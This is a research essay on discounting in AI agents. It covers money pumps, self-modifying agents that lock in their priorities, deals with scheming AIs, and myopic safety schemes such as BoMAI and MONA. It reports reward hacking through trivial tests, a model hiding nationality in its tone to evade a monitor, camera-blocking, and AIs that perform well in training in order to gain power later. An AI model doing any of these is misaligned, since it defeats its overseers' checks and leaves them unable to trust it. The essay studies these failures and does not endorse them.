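Many philosophers think that preference reversals are irrational because other people can exploit them. Suppose the agent in the dollar example is due to receive $100 on day 30. On day 0 a trader offers to replace it with $110 on day 31 for a 50-cent fee. The agent accepts, since it would pay up to 99 cents. On day 30 the trader offers to switch it back to the $100 for a $5 fee, and it accepts again, since it would now pay up to $8.33. It ends up with the original $100, less $5.50 in fees. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump. Podgorski describes a similar case and notes that, since Strotz, several proofs have identified only one systematic way of discounting that avoids the problem.

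A foresighted agent refuses these trades because it predicts on day 0 that it would reverse the swap on day 30. It might instead pay for a way to hold itself to the swap, such as a contract that fines it $10 if it takes the $100. On day 30 it would then choose between $90 at once and $110 the next day, which it values at $91.70, so it would wait and never pay the fine.

But foresight doesn't protect the agent from every trader. Suppose it is due to receive $110 on day 31, and a trader announces that on day 30 he will offer $95 for it. The agent knows it will accept. On day 0 it values the $110 at 15.3 and the $95 at 13.6, so it would pay the trader up to $1.70 to stay away. If it pays him $1 because it can't rely on itself to refuse the offer, it ends up a dollar poorer than if it had kept the dollar and refused, as it was able to do.

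Philosophers disagree about whether being exploitable in this way makes an agent irrational. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) points out that nobody can exploit an agent that sticks to its plans, but argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to stick to them. On this view, rationality applies to each action and not to the whole series, so an agent could lose money over a series of trades without making a mistake in any of them.

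*Money-Pump Arguments* defends the opposite side. It uses money pumps to support the axioms of expected utility theory, and it tries to rebut the objections that a rational agent could escape through foresight or by sticking to a plan. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) targets an agent with cyclic preferences, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. An earlier pump could exploit such an agent, even one that reasoned backwards from its final choice, but that reasoning assumed the agent would still trust its own rationality after acting irrationally. The newer pump avoids this assumption. Neither pump applies directly to the agent in the dollar example, because its preferences on any single day contain no cycle.

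The charge of irrationality looks weaker if we treat the agent on day 0 and the agent on day 30 as two people. If Anna pays to turn the office heating up and Ben pays to turn it down, they waste money, but neither is irrational, because they want different things. Someone who calls the discounting agent irrational has to explain why its preferences on different days should agree when Anna's and Ben's need not. Podgorski considers a common defence of discounting that starts from a similar thought and holds that people may care less about their distant future selves because they will share fewer memories and values with them.

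Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, calls that defence roughly the best justification for discounting, but argues that its standard version can support only an exploitable form. The standard version gives people two reasons to care about their future selves: direct psychological connections, such as shared memories, and the unbroken chain that links each self to the next. Suppose the connections fade by 10% a year while the chain always adds the same amount, so that the total weight after t years is 0.8 × 0.9^t + 0.2. The first year of delay then reduces the weight by 8%, but the thirty-first by only about 1.4%. Because the percentage falls with delay, someone with these weights can reverse her plans, as a hyperbolic discounter does.

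Podgorski adds that psychological connections don't always weaken with time. A student who is about to go through a brief phase of radical politics may have more in common with herself in ten years than with herself next year. An AI's connections to its later versions could be even less regular, since one update might change its values overnight and another might restore them.

What an inconsistent AI will do matters more to designers than whether it is irrational. A naive AI could waste resources by starting projects and then cancelling them. A foresighted one would look for ways to bind itself to its plans, and a superintelligent one might have a very effective way to do so.

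### Agents that rewrite themselves

An agent that can change its own code can hold itself to its plans without contracts or fines. Its discount function measures delay from the present, which moves forward every day, but the agent can rewrite the function to measure delay from the date of the rewrite instead. If the agent in the dollar example did this on day 0, it would still measure delays from day 0 when it reached day 30. It would give the $100 a weight of 1/7 and the $110 a weight of 1/7.2, so it would wait for the $110.

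After the rewrite, the agent's weights depend only on dates, so it meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition and has no further reversals, though it can still change its plans when it learns something new. An effortless rewrite can't make things worse as judged by the agent's weights on that day, because the rewritten agent will do whatever those weights recommend. Any agent that foresees its own reversals therefore has a reason to rewrite itself. A naive agent sees no need to, and one that discounts steeply might put off the rewrite if it took a lot of effort.

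The agent also has reason to act soon, because each day's weights favour fixing that day as the starting point for discounting. If an AI that starts work in 2030 doesn't learn how to rewrite itself until 2034, it will lock in the priorities it has in 2034. Banning self-modification might not prevent this, because the AI could build another agent instead, as Omohundro argued about self-improvement.

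Rewriting turns a sliding window into a fixed end date. Suppose an AI with a ten-year window rewrites itself at the start of 2030. It will then care about everything up to the end of 2039 and nothing after that. Without the rewrite, it might have ignored a reactor failure due in 2043 until 2034, when it would have started to care and could have repaired the reactor in time. After the rewrite, it never has a reason to repair the reactor. Designers who had relied on the window to keep moving would have an AI that cares about nothing after a date they didn't choose.

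A hyperbolic discounter that fixed its starting point would instead become more and more patient. Suppose its weight is 1/(1 + 0.2t), with t now in years. Without this rewrite, it always counts a one-year delay from the present as a loss of 17%. With it, the loss for a one-year delay is only about 6% after ten years, 0.9% after a hundred and 0.1% after a thousand. The AI's later choices would resemble those of a time-neutral agent, and it would have the stronger incentives to gain lasting power and avoid shutdown that the previous sections described. Designers who saw it act impatiently in its first few months could not count on it to stay impatient.

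The AI would not want to undo the change, since its new weights would always support keeping them. People could not easily say that it had chosen the wrong date, either. Its 2030 priorities would prevail over the ones it would otherwise have had in 2040 only because it could act first. Designers can avoid leaving this choice to the AI by giving it consistent weights from the start, either exponential ones or ones they tie to dates themselves.

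## Costs of consistent discounting to the agent and to others

An exponential discounter keeps to its plans, so it is safe from the money pumps of the previous section.

An AI that discounts consistently also has little reason to change its discount rate. Suppose an AI with a pure rate of 5% a year can give up 1 unit of utility now to gain 2 units in 30 years. It values the later gain at 0.46 units, so it declines. If it rewrote itself to discount at 1%, it would value the gain at 1.48 units and accept. But it still discounts at 5% when deciding whether to rewrite itself, so it would count the result as a loss of 0.54 units. Greater intelligence would help it foresee this loss but would not give it a reason to accept the loss.

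An agent that discounts consistently can still lose most of its share of an economy to others who can wait longer, and get the worse terms in most bargains with them.

### Losing ground in a shared market

Whether an agent builds up capital depends on how its pure rate compares with the return. If capital earns 3% a year, an agent with a pure rate of 1% gets richer every year and one with a rate of 5% gets poorer. The economist Takashi Hayashi notes that a constant interest rate generally divides households into those whose wealth shrinks towards nothing or a bare subsistence level and those whose wealth grows without limit.

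In a whole economy, the return falls as capital accumulates, until it equals the pure rate of the most patient agent, who then has no reason to save more. Everyone else is still spending down their capital at that point. Ramsey considered families with different pure rates, and they split in this way into "the thrifty" and "the improvident". Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of the result for households that earn wages and cannot borrow against them. In the steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages. Later economists found that the impatient households lose all their capital on every possible path of the economy in continuous time, but not necessarily when time runs in steps. An impatient AI might end up worse off than Becker's impatient households, because its wages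 would disappear if newer AIs could do its work for less.

The decline is fairly quick. With logarithmic utility (η = 1 in the Ramsey rule), an agent spends a constant share of its wealth each year, equal to its pure rate ρ, so its wealth grows at r − ρ. The table shows two agents that each start with 100 units and earn r = 3%, compounded continuously.

| Year | Wealth at 1% | Spending at 1% | Wealth at 5% | Spending at 5% | Wealth ratio |
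|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 5.0 | 1 |
| 40 | 223 | 2.2 | 45 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 100 | 739 | 7.4 | 14 | 0.7 | 55 |
| 200 | 5,460 | 55 | 1.8 | 0.09 | 2,981 |

After a century the ratio is e⁴, or about 55, whatever the return, because both agents earn the same return. The ratio does depend on η, and with η = 2 it is only about 7. With linear utility and a 3% return, the 5% agent would spend all its wealth at once.

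Some models avoid this outcome. In *Strategic Growth with Recursive Preferences* (2016), agents become more patient as they get richer and consider how their own saving affects the others, and all of them end up with some capital. This model may suit an economy with a few very large AIs better than Becker's does, because an AI that owned a third of all capital would notice that buying more lowered its own returns. In Bouché and Pakhnin's *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, new agents keep arriving with no wealth. Depending on the circumstances, either the most patient agents own everything or some less patient agents hold capital too. A likely reason is that the newcomers need capital to work with, which keeps the return high enough for less patient agents to save too.

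### Bargaining against a patient opponent

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) studied two players who must divide a pie of size 1. The first proposes a split. The second can accept it, or reject it and make a counter-offer one round later, and they alternate until one accepts. Their discount factors per round are d₁ and d₂.

Let x be the share that the first player asks for when it is its turn to propose, and y the share that the second asks for on its own turn. Each leaves the other just enough to make accepting as good as waiting a round:

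1 − x = d₂·y

1 − y = d₁·x

Solving these equations gives the first player's share:

x = (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂)

If the first player has a discount factor of 0.99 and the second 0.9, the first gets about 92% of the pie. Moving first hardly matters, since the patient player would still get about 91% if its opponent made the first offer. Two players with a factor of 0.99 split the pie almost evenly. If the rounds become very short, the patient player's share depends only on the two yearly discount rates. An AI that discounts at 1% then gets five-sixths of the pie against one that discounts at 5%.

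Rubinstein also considered players who lose a fixed amount in each round. If the first player loses 0.01 of the pie per round and the second loses 0.02, the first gets the whole pie. If the losses are swapped, the first player gets only 0.01. A small difference in losses can therefore decide who gets all or nearly all of the pie, at least when the players know each other's losses and reason perfectly.

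People don't behave quite like this. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and found that learning and fairness, as well as rationality, affected the outcome. The model that fitted the results included a bias towards refusing unequal offers. An impatient AI with a firm reputation for refusing such offers might do better than the formula predicts.

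Bargaining can also give an agent a reason to change its exponential discount rate, which would otherwise be stable. Suppose an AI with a discount factor of 0.9 is about to negotiate with an opponent at 0.99, who moves first. The AI can expect about 8% of the pie. If it first raised its own factor to 0.99, and its opponent could verify the change, it would get almost 50%. They would still agree in the first round, so the AI would gain even by its old discount factor. But becoming more patient about everything would have serious drawbacks, and the AI would probably do better to send a patient representative with authority over only this deal.

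### Exploitation or a fair price?

In the market, the impatient agent gets the spending plan it prefers. It spends more than the patient agent for the first 40 years in the table, which are the years it cares about most. By its own weights, having to follow the patient agent's plan would be as bad as losing 55% of its wealth at the start. An agent in a money pump, by contrast, pays fees and ends up with the option it started with, so it seems wrong to call the market outcome exploitation in that sense, however poor the impatient agent becomes.

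The patient agent's gain is harder to defend as fair in the bargaining case than in the market. In the market, the agent gives up early spending to become rich later. In Rubinstein's game, the players agree at once, so the agent gives up nothing and gets 92% merely because it could have waited. Whether this is unfair depends on whether a strong bargaining position can justify a larger share, which people also dispute about human bargains.

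Designers may have to care about consistent discounting whether or not it harms the agent. If an AI negotiates for a hospital and discounts steeply, its impatience leaves the hospital with worse contracts.

### Paying an impatient AI early

People could also take advantage of an AI's impatience. Suppose an AI expects to control resources that would give it a million units of utility a year, starting in 30 years and lasting forever. At a continuous pure discount rate of 20%, it would value this prospect at about 12,000 units today, compared with about 74 million at a rate of 1%. If an AI with the 20% rate would accept 20,000 units now to give up its later influence, both the AI and the people making the offer could gain.

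Such a deal works only if the AI really is impatient. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* discusses bargains with AIs that hide their true goals but aren't yet powerful enough to take over. It lists private information among the obstacles, since each side can gain by misrepresenting itself. An impatient AI might pose as patient to get a better offer. Worse, a patient AI might fake impatience, take the 20,000 units and still pursue its plans.

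Paying an impatient AI also requires something harmless that it wants soon. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* classifies payments by how freely the AI can spend them and how much lasting influence they give it. According to the paper, payments that give little lasting influence would probably appeal mostly to AIs with short-term and limited aims, while ambitious, far-sighted AIs would want influence. An impatient AI is therefore convenient to pay, unless what it wants soon is dangerous, such as a large amount of unsupervised computing power.

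Redwood Research proposes holding most of an AI's payment in escrow until people can check whether it kept its side of the deal, but acknowledges that this suits AIs without high discount rates. Delay raises the payment needed to win the cooperation of an AI that discounts the future. In an example from Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), an AI has sharply diminishing returns to money, a 50% chance of a successful rebellion and 51% confidence that people will pay what they promise. It would cooperate for $394 paid immediately. If payment takes five years and the AI discounts at 10% a year, it would need about $633. By the same arithmetic, an AI that discounted at 50% a year would need about $3,000.

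Paying at once avoids that increase, but the AI then has no later payment to lose if it breaks its word. This makes a long-term promise, such as not seizing power in 2060, much harder to buy. The safest purchases are therefore things the AI can hand over when it is paid, such as details of a security flaw or evidence of its own misalignment. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* considers such evidence the most promising purchase because people could verify it immediately.

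Regular wages do not solve the problem, because an impatient AI discounts the later payments even though the next one is never far away. At an annual discount rate of 20%, a permanent wage is worth only about five years' pay to the AI, so it would risk the wage for any quick gain worth more than that. At 1%, the same wage is worth a hundred years' pay and deters the AI from much larger temptations.

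An AI can more easily believe people's side of a bargain if they pay early, because it doesn't have to rely on a long-term guarantee. A commenter on *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* warns that AI companies can't guarantee promises about the distant future, since there may be no particular company with the power to keep them, and that making such promises could damage the companies' credibility.

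A rival could also offer the AI an early reward. Forethought argues that rivals would struggle to outbid the developers of the AI it describes, because that AI cares more about whether an offer is credible than how large it is, and would trust its developers more than strangers. That protection comes from the AI's aversion to risk. An impatient AI with linear utility would take the offer with the highest expected value, so anyone who could reward it promptly might gain its cooperation.

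*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* raises a different worry. If an AI wants to disempower its developers but also has desires that are easy to satisfy, satisfying those desires leaves it free to concentrate on disempowering them. A deal with an impatient AI could fail in this way if only some of its goals were short-term. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests that if satisfying an AI takes almost no resources, it may be morally wrong for its developers to refuse until it gives them something in return.

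### Harm left for later

Impatience can also harm people who never made a deal with the AI. Yudkowsky's planner with a thousand-year horizon, described earlier, would let the galaxy explode in year 1,001 for the smallest gain before then. An exponential discounter would require a larger gain, but still a very small one. If it gets one unit of utility a year, and the explosion would end this permanently after 1,000 years, then at a pure discount rate of 1% it would accept the explosion in exchange for two extra days' worth of utility now. At 5%, less than a trillionth of a second's worth would be enough.

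The agent with the 1% rate won't remain so indifferent to the explosion. In year 900, it would give up about 37 years' worth of utility to prevent it. The agent would have planned from the start to do this if prevention was still possible, so its preferences have not reversed. An exponential discounter therefore tends to leave prevention until late, and the serious danger comes from harms that can only be prevented early, such as a leak from a waste store that nobody can reopen.

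The earlier reply to Yudkowsky was that an AI serving people's wishes until the cut-off would prevent the explosion, but the AI might just postpone it. If people cared only about the next hundred years, the AI could satisfy them by letting the galaxy explode in year 1,101.

The reply works better if the AI counts each wish when somebody holds it. Many people alive today want humanity to survive for millions of years. If an AI with a pure discount rate of 5% gave that wish its full weight now, it would still count an explosion in year 1,001 as a loss today. It would have to count whether the wish actually came true, because otherwise it could satisfy everyone by hiding the danger. Someone who thinks it is unjust to discount people's welfare would still want the AI to count later people's welfare equally, whatever earlier people wished.

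### The time-travel argument

In 2008 Yudkowsky reported an argument by Carl Shulman that an AI with a 5% discount rate would have an almost infinite incentive to spend all its resources on time travel. If utility next year counts for less than utility now, the same formula makes utility last year count for more. One unit of utility delivered 1,000 years ago would be worth about 1.5 × 10²¹ units today. An attempt to deliver it with a one in 10²⁰ chance of success would still be worth about 15 units, so the AI might search for a wormhole with an exit in the past instead of doing anything useful.

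Some commenters answered that an impatient AI would be especially unlikely to waste time on a hopeless project like time travel. But the weight the AI gives to a date keeps growing with distance into the past, and for a date a million years ago it is a number with more than 21,000 digits. A low probability of success would not deter the AI unless that probability fell as fast as the weight grew, or the AI considered time travel strictly impossible.

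A better answer is that designers don't have to extend the formula backwards. The discounted sum as defined at the start covers only the present and the future. Designers could give past utility a weight of zero, and the AI would still be time-consistent, because consistency depends only on the weights of steps it has yet to reach. An AI that discounts by its own steps also has no incentive to travel to the past, since arriving in the year 1000 would be its next step. The argument applies only to objectives that assign a weight to each calendar date, with weights that rise without limit into the past.

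A time-neutral AI could have a similar incentive if its resources grew exponentially. At 5% growth, one unit of resources sent back 1,000 years would also become 1.5 × 10²¹ units by now. Physical limits on growth would eventually cap this gain, whereas a pure discount rate written into an objective has no such limit. One commenter said that an AI without discounting might instead spend everything on trying to escape the universe before its usable energy ran out. The search for time travel and the search for an escape both resemble the case of the stranger who promises an AI 10¹⁰⁰ units for a power station, and a limit on total utility would prevent all three.

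### Would competition favour patient AIs?

The wealth table is also a simple model of selection. If many AIs with different discount rates owned capital and earned the same return, the patient ones would eventually control nearly all the capital, even if designers had made most AIs impatient. With logarithmic utility, a pure discount rate of zero gives the fastest growth because the AI reinvests everything. An AI that wanted to own resources for their own sake would also reinvest everything. Competition would therefore favour behaviour that looks patient, but the winners need not care about the distant future.

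Patience is not the only trait that affects growth. Forethought's risk-averse AIs would avoid risky investments so strongly that they could hardly increase their wealth. Suppose a cautious AI with a pure discount rate of 1% a year earns 2% on safe assets, while a bolder one with a rate of 3% earns a compound 7%. With logarithmic utility, the cautious AI's wealth grows by 1% a year and the bolder one's by 4%. After a century, the bolder, less patient AI has about 20 times as much. An impatient AI might also win by seizing resources while its patient rivals were still investing, a possibility the model excludes by assuming that nobody can steal.

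Redwood Research points out that AIs can't currently own capital in their own names because the law doesn't treat them as persons. Companies decide which AIs to copy, based largely on how useful they are to customers. Companies have no direct reason to prefer an AI that cares about the year 2500, but they do have reason to want one that can carry out a long project, and training for that could unintentionally make AIs more patient.

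There is little evidence about which of these pressures is stronger. The economic models describe households with fixed preferences and secure property, and nobody has observed a population of AIs competing for wealth over decades. GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, discounted more steeply than human participants when researchers offered it choices between sooner and later payments, but one old model's answers about hypothetical money are very weak evidence about which AIs would prosper in a market.

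If people let AIs own capital, they could weaken the selection for patience by taxing that capital. In the logarithmic model, an extra annual tax of 4% on the wealth of the AI with the 1% discount rate would make its wealth grow no faster than that of the AI with the 5% rate. The tax office would need to know each AI's discount rate. Otherwise, it would have to tax large fortunes more heavily regardless of the owner's rate, which would also slow the growth of fortunes made through risky investment or theft.

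## Short-horizon objectives as a safety measure

Taxing patient AIs would be unnecessary if designers could build AIs that cared only about their current task. An AI with such a myopic objective gains nothing from power it could use only after the task ends. If its task is to answer a chemist's question within the hour, controlling a data centre next year would not help it, and it has no reason to resist being switched off once the hour is over.

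A large enough prize can make up for ordinary discounting, as it did in the seizure model, but no prize can make up for a weight of zero. This argument covers only power that takes longer than the task to become useful. The AI might still seize whatever would help it answer the chemist sooner, and it would give no weight to whether its answer poisoned someone the following week. Designers who rely on myopia therefore have to control what the AI can reach during the task, and someone has to check its work before using it.

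### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and gives it a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode lasts a fixed number of steps, but if the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer ends the episode before the door opens and records a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

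The argument for safety has four steps:

1. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room.
3. By then the episode is over and its rewards are final.
4. Changing the outside world therefore can't increase the reward that BoMAI is trying to maximise.

Even if BoMAI could work out exactly how to take over the world, doing so would not help it achieve its objective. Cohen and colleagues present this as an exception to instrumental convergence.

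BoMAI learns how its world works by considering a huge set of programs, each of which predicts what the operator will type and what reward will follow. It plans each episode with the program that currently seems most probable. In some episodes, BoMAI hands over to a human mentor, who chooses the actions instead. It does this more often when it expects to learn more from it. Cohen and colleagues prove that these handovers become rare and that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would. Their proof assumes that the possibilities BoMAI considers include the true world and how the mentor actually acts.

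The four steps are about the real room, but BoMAI acts on its beliefs about the room. It might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, rather than the number the operator typed. It could then expect more reward from tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that later overwrites the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit everything BoMAI has seen, so it can't learn from experience which is right.

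Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making BoMAI favour programs that need little memory during an episode. A program can use unlimited memory between episodes, but each extra cell it needs during an episode multiplies its initial probability by β, a number below 1. A program that predicts a reward from tampering has to keep track of the outside world during the episode, which takes memory that a program can do without if it treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens. If β is 0.5 and the tampering program needs 20 more cells, it starts with about a millionth of the other program's probability.

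According to Cohen and colleagues' safety theorem, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless programs approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The theorem assumes that any harmful program accurate enough to compete needs more memory than a perfectly accurate one. Nobody has proved this assumption. As indirect evidence, they report that among AIs that scored above the median on a public set of learning tasks, those in larger environments used more memory.

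Even if the assumption holds, the theorem gives no date by which BoMAI becomes harmless, and a very capable agent might do damage before then. Nobody could run BoMAI as specified, because it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives. It is useful as a precise example for designers of more practical systems.

Inside the room, BoMAI still has an incentive to convince the operator, whether or not its answer is right. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous and think people could fix it by trial and error. For example, the operator could ask BoMAI in another episode for the best argument against its own proposal. Their view seems too relaxed for some tasks. If BoMAI designed a drug that looked convincing but had a fatal flaw, the harm would start after the operator left the room with the design, and BoMAI would have no motive to cause or prevent it.

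### Rewarding one step at a time

Most useful AIs can't work in a sealed room. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a way to train ordinary AI systems with a short horizon, called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval.

Short-horizon objectives are meant to limit reward hacking, where an AI earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. In a multi-step hack, an early action sets up a later one, as when a burglar disables a camera before opening the safe. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits each action with the discounted sum of all rewards from that step on.

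MONA sets gamma to zero, which leaves only r(i), the reward at the current step i, and adds an overseer's judgement of the action:

r(i) + approval(i)

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task, and the overseer makes it without seeing what happens next. The AI can therefore learn to take actions that have later benefits, as long as the overseer can see why the actions would help.

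Suppose an AI writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough and trivial tests both earn a reward of 0.9 for being correct, but the program will pass 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones, which adds a reward of 0.6 or 1.0. Ordinary training with a gamma of 1 uses the totals, 1.5 and 1.9, so it teaches the AI to write trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step on the 0.9 alone, so the AI gains nothing by making its later work easier. An overseer who approved of thorough tests would give the AI a reason to write them.

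Farquhar and colleagues ran a version of this task with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, training it ten times with each method. Under ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests and earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. With MONA, it earned a lower reward but wrote better programs. The models tried writing trivial tests under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced this.

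In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers generated the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the information in its tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor hardly ever penalised this, with an average penalty below 0.002 out of 1. When the researchers switched the nationality on an application, the ordinarily trained models' decisions got much worse. The MONA models' decisions didn't change, and these models scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

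The third experiment used a small simulated grid with two boxes, where an agent was supposed to push only one into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent gets 1 unit of reward per box and loses 0.01 per step. Pushing in one box might take 10 steps and earn 0.9, while blocking the camera and pushing in both might take 30 steps and earn 1.7. An agent that optimised one step at a time with accurate approval pushed in one box, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the intended task. Even with very inaccurate approval, the researchers could find a horizon that let the agent complete the task without learning to block the camera.

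### Where approval fails, and what it costs

The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and used the result as the approval. The model soon learned to signal the nationality to the copy through its tone, and the hack returned. They describe a range of ways to produce approval. In the safest, the overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself. At the other extreme, she lets the AI finish it in the real world and reports the result, which amounts to ordinary training. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the grid experiment and uses approval learned by a model to study this range, which it treats as an open problem.

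MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. An AI can also try to fool the overseer into approving a bad action. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step small enough to judge reliably, but they admit that this may be a severe limitation for a strongly superhuman AI, and that its extent is unknown.

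The main drawback of MONA is that the AI won't learn good strategies that surprise its overseer. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance. MONA can't exclude hacks without also excluding such moves, because both succeed through consequences that the overseer didn't foresee.

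For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose hacks people can probably still detect and correct. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also notes the loss of performance. It says that most related methods are untested on leading AI systems, and describes myopic training with approval as an exception. But the tests of MONA on language models had only two steps, so they don't show how much performance it would lose on a project with hundreds.

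### The training discount and the trained system's preferences

MONA controls what training rewards, but an AI may end up caring about something else. During training, gamma sets how much credit an action gets for later rewards, and the algorithm adjusts the AI's parameters to make well-credited actions more likely. Gamma isn't one of those parameters, and the finished AI doesn't have to calculate a discounted sum. BoMAI is different because its designers write its objective into it as a formula.

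If developers train an AI on one-hour programming tasks and give no reward for anything after the hour, they might get an AI whose only goal is to finish each task well. They might instead get one whose goal is for a particular programming language to be dominant in 2050, and which finishes each task well so that the developers will keep it and give it more access. Both AIs earn the same reward, so the developers can't tell from the reward which one they have.

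In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses "scheming" to mean performing well in training in order to gain power later. He thinks a very wide variety of goals could motivate scheming, because power helps with so many of them. He describes two ways an AI could come to have goals that extend beyond the training episode. It might acquire such a goal for reasons unrelated to scheming, for example because it learns to value good software and nothing in its training sets a time limit on that value. Or training might strengthen the goal precisely because an AI that has it will try hard to score well.

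Developers could test an AI for goals that extend beyond the training episode by offering it chances to give up reward now for some benefit after the episode, and train it to refuse. Carlsmith discusses adversarial training of this general kind. An AI that recognised the test could refuse to avoid being found out, so a good result would be most reassuring when the AI is too weak to recognise the test.

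An AI can also learn goals with a shorter horizon than its training objective. For example, an AI trained on month-long projects with a discount factor close to 1 might learn to care only about the next item on its list, if working through the list is enough to earn the reward.

### Incentives that reach past the current step

Developers can also reward far-sighted behaviour without meaning to. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* with a game in which an agent repeatedly plays against its own previous move. The table shows the agent's reward at each step.

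| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gains the agent half a unit of reward now and loses it one unit at the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2. With a discount factor (gamma) of zero, the agent should ignore the next step and defect, and under a standard learning method it nearly always did.

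The agents began to cooperate often when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Cooperation was especially common in large populations with frequent replacement. Each agent still learned with a gamma of zero, but the selection favoured agents that were benefiting from their earlier cooperation. This happened even when the researchers applied the selection after every step, probably because an agent that cooperates now has usually cooperated before and so tends to have a higher reward.

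Another common method, Q-learning, sometimes produced cooperation without any selection between agents. It estimates the value of each move from past rewards. An agent that mostly repeats its last move often gets 0 for cooperating after cooperating and −1/2 for defecting after defecting, so cooperating can look as good as defecting. In three of five runs with a gamma of zero, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

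Krueger and colleagues largely solved the problem in this game by moving the agents between copies of it, so that each agent's cooperation benefited whichever agent came next, but in one setting the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The same remedy failed in a simulation of a news service that learned to predict what its users would click. Population-based training improved the predictions sooner, but it also changed the users' interests faster and further, which made the users easier to predict.

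The agents in the game had only one adjustable number, so they can hardly have cared about the future. But the experiment shows that setting gamma to zero doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. For example, an AI company might train a model one step at a time, as MONA requires, and then keep whichever version has the most returning customers after three months. This selection would favour versions that make people depend on them, even though no training step rewarded dependence.

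### What language models choose when offered money later

Since the training settings don't reveal how far ahead an AI cares about outcomes, several researchers have asked language models directly. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 paid 1 to 60 months later. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that sum was $1,500 after a year, for instance, the model gave money a year away two thirds the weight of money now.

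*Utility Engineering* found that a hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely and an exponential one fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic fit also improved with model size, although the main analysis left out models whose answers formed no consistent curve. The paper concludes that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The shape of the curve alone can't support that conclusion, because a hyperbolic curve can be steep. For example, after 60 months, hyperbolic discounting with κ = 0.1 per month leaves a weight of 0.14, while exponential discounting at 1% a month leaves 0.55.

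Estimated discount rates suggest that models answer more patiently than people. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports hyperbolic rates of 0.0016 to 0.0025 for Qwen3, Gemini and Claude models, against 0.013 for a human comparison group. If these are rates per day, as is usual in such experiments, a reward loses half its value after about 77 days for the people and 400 to 625 days for the models.

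*Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people from 53 countries and also found the models near the patient end. It used a formula that gives a reward t periods away a weight of β·δ^t, where β reflects any special preference for the present and δ reflects ordinary patience. Four of the models had a δ above 1, which means that a reward's weight increased with delay. Gemini's median β was 1.13, which implies a bias against the present. These values may mean that the models had no stable time preference.

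*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) supports that suspicion. A model that discounts should choose a larger, later payment more often as the extra money increases and less often as the delay increases. Most of the models tested didn't follow this pattern, and switching a model's step-by-step reasoning on or off changed the discounting implied by its choices.

The models may also be imitating people. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a conversation in which a model, asked to explain its choice, replied that it had no preferences or use for money and had estimated what a typical impatient human would choose. Such explanations aren't reliable evidence of how a model produced its answer, but this one is plausible because many textbooks describe this classic experiment.

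Researchers can change a model's answers by altering its internal activity. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) measured how the internal activity of Qwen3 models differed between short-term and long-term answers, then added or subtracted that difference while a model was running. This strongly changed the models' choices on new questions about time. The effect on a trip-planning test was moderate and irregular, and more long-term steering didn't steadily improve the plans.

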